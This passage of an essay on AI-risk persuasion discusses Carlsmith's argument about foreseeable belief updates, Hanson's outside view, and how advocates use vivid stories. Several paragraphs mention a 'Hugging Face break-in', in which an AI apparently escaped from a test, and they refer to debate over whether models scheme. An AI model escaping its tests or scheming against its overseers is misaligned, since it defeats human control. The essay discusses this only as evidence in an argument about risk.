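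A rise in worry can be foreseeable without being a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers can expect not to see the sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that they will see it and their estimate will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. A passenger who jumps to 50% when the sign fails to appear has either learned something else or misjudged the river earlier.

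The same arithmetic limits how far people should expect their beliefs to move. Nobody should think it more than 10% likely that their own estimate will later rise tenfold. This is awkward for people who dismiss the risk until some authority endorses it. If there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish a convincing paper, and the paper would raise someone's estimate to 1%, that estimate should already be at least one in a thousand. The limit is equally awkward for people who are 99.99% sure of doom, who should think it at most 1% likely that their certainty will ever fall to 99%.

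The weak point is the assumption that one's later reaction can be trusted. The table shows that 18% and 50% don't fit together, but the person could also restore consistency by deciding that the 50% would come from panic. Carlsmith raises this objection. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't worry more today because of it. He calls the choice a judgement call and usually trusts his future self, who will have more information. That is a good reason to trust the later reaction only if the new information causes the alarm. A nervous passenger also has new information, such as the noise of the engines, but it is almost no evidence about the chance of a crash.

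Carlsmith also compares a journalist, who may have an accurate count of casualties in a war, with a soldier, who knows what a casualty means. The comparison suggests that being close to a danger helps people grasp how bad it is, but not necessarily how likely it is. Carlsmith's argument is about likelihood, so the soldier's kind of knowledge isn't enough to support it.

Closeness can reassure people as well. Carlsmith says that if his future self looks at an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than expected, his present self should take that just as seriously. But reassurance can mislead. People get used to new technology quickly, and when a machine does something they once feared while their own lives go on as before, they may decide that it can't be the thing they feared. Järviniemi's doubts about scheming are better reassurance because they came from working out what scheming would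 require a model to do.

Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say that they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only abstract arguments as a reason for comfort. Advocates who present the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of danger should avoid this mistake. If an escape makes catastrophe more likely, then a long period in which capable models had the chance to escape and did not should make it less likely.

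### When nearness improves judgement

Hanson has also suggested that people usually balance ideals and practical limits well in near choices. Readers objected that people close to a decision hit the snooze button, drive home drunk and put off saving for retirement. They argued that people make sensible plans to prevent such behavior when the decision is still distant, for instance by handing someone else the car keys.

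Hanson himself gives an example of closeness misleading people. While doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw, he several times checked every piece and felt sure that many were missing. He then reasoned that a puzzle was unlikely to lack so many pieces, and in the end only one was missing. He recommends this "outside view", which means considering how similar cases usually turn out, because people absorbed in the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. Detailed scenarios can also make people overconfident, because they invite the conjunction fallacy. But the outside view depends on having similar cases, and there are none of a species building something more intelligent than itself.

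A listener may start to feel that the risk is near because they have learned a fact or noticed what an existing belief implies. Someone who thinks that uncontrollable AI will probably arrive within ten years, but has never connected this with their own children, judges the danger more accurately after making the connection. In other cases only the feeling changes, as it does for the passenger with a phobia. The As-If Machine could presumably produce that feeling about an invented danger, so an advocate can't take the feeling as a sign that the listener now judges the risk better.

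The zip experiments suggest that asking people to explain a subject could make it concrete without favouring either side. An advocate would have to say how an AI would get from a computer network to killing everyone, and a sceptic would have to say how people would notice and stop it. Trying to explain this might make either of them less certain.

A true story can also mislead listeners if they conclude too much from it. People who hear about the Hugging Face break-in should become much more confident that AI can escape from a test, but only somewhat more confident that it could cause human extinction. The focus groups found the story persuasive, but nobody reported how much it changed each belief.
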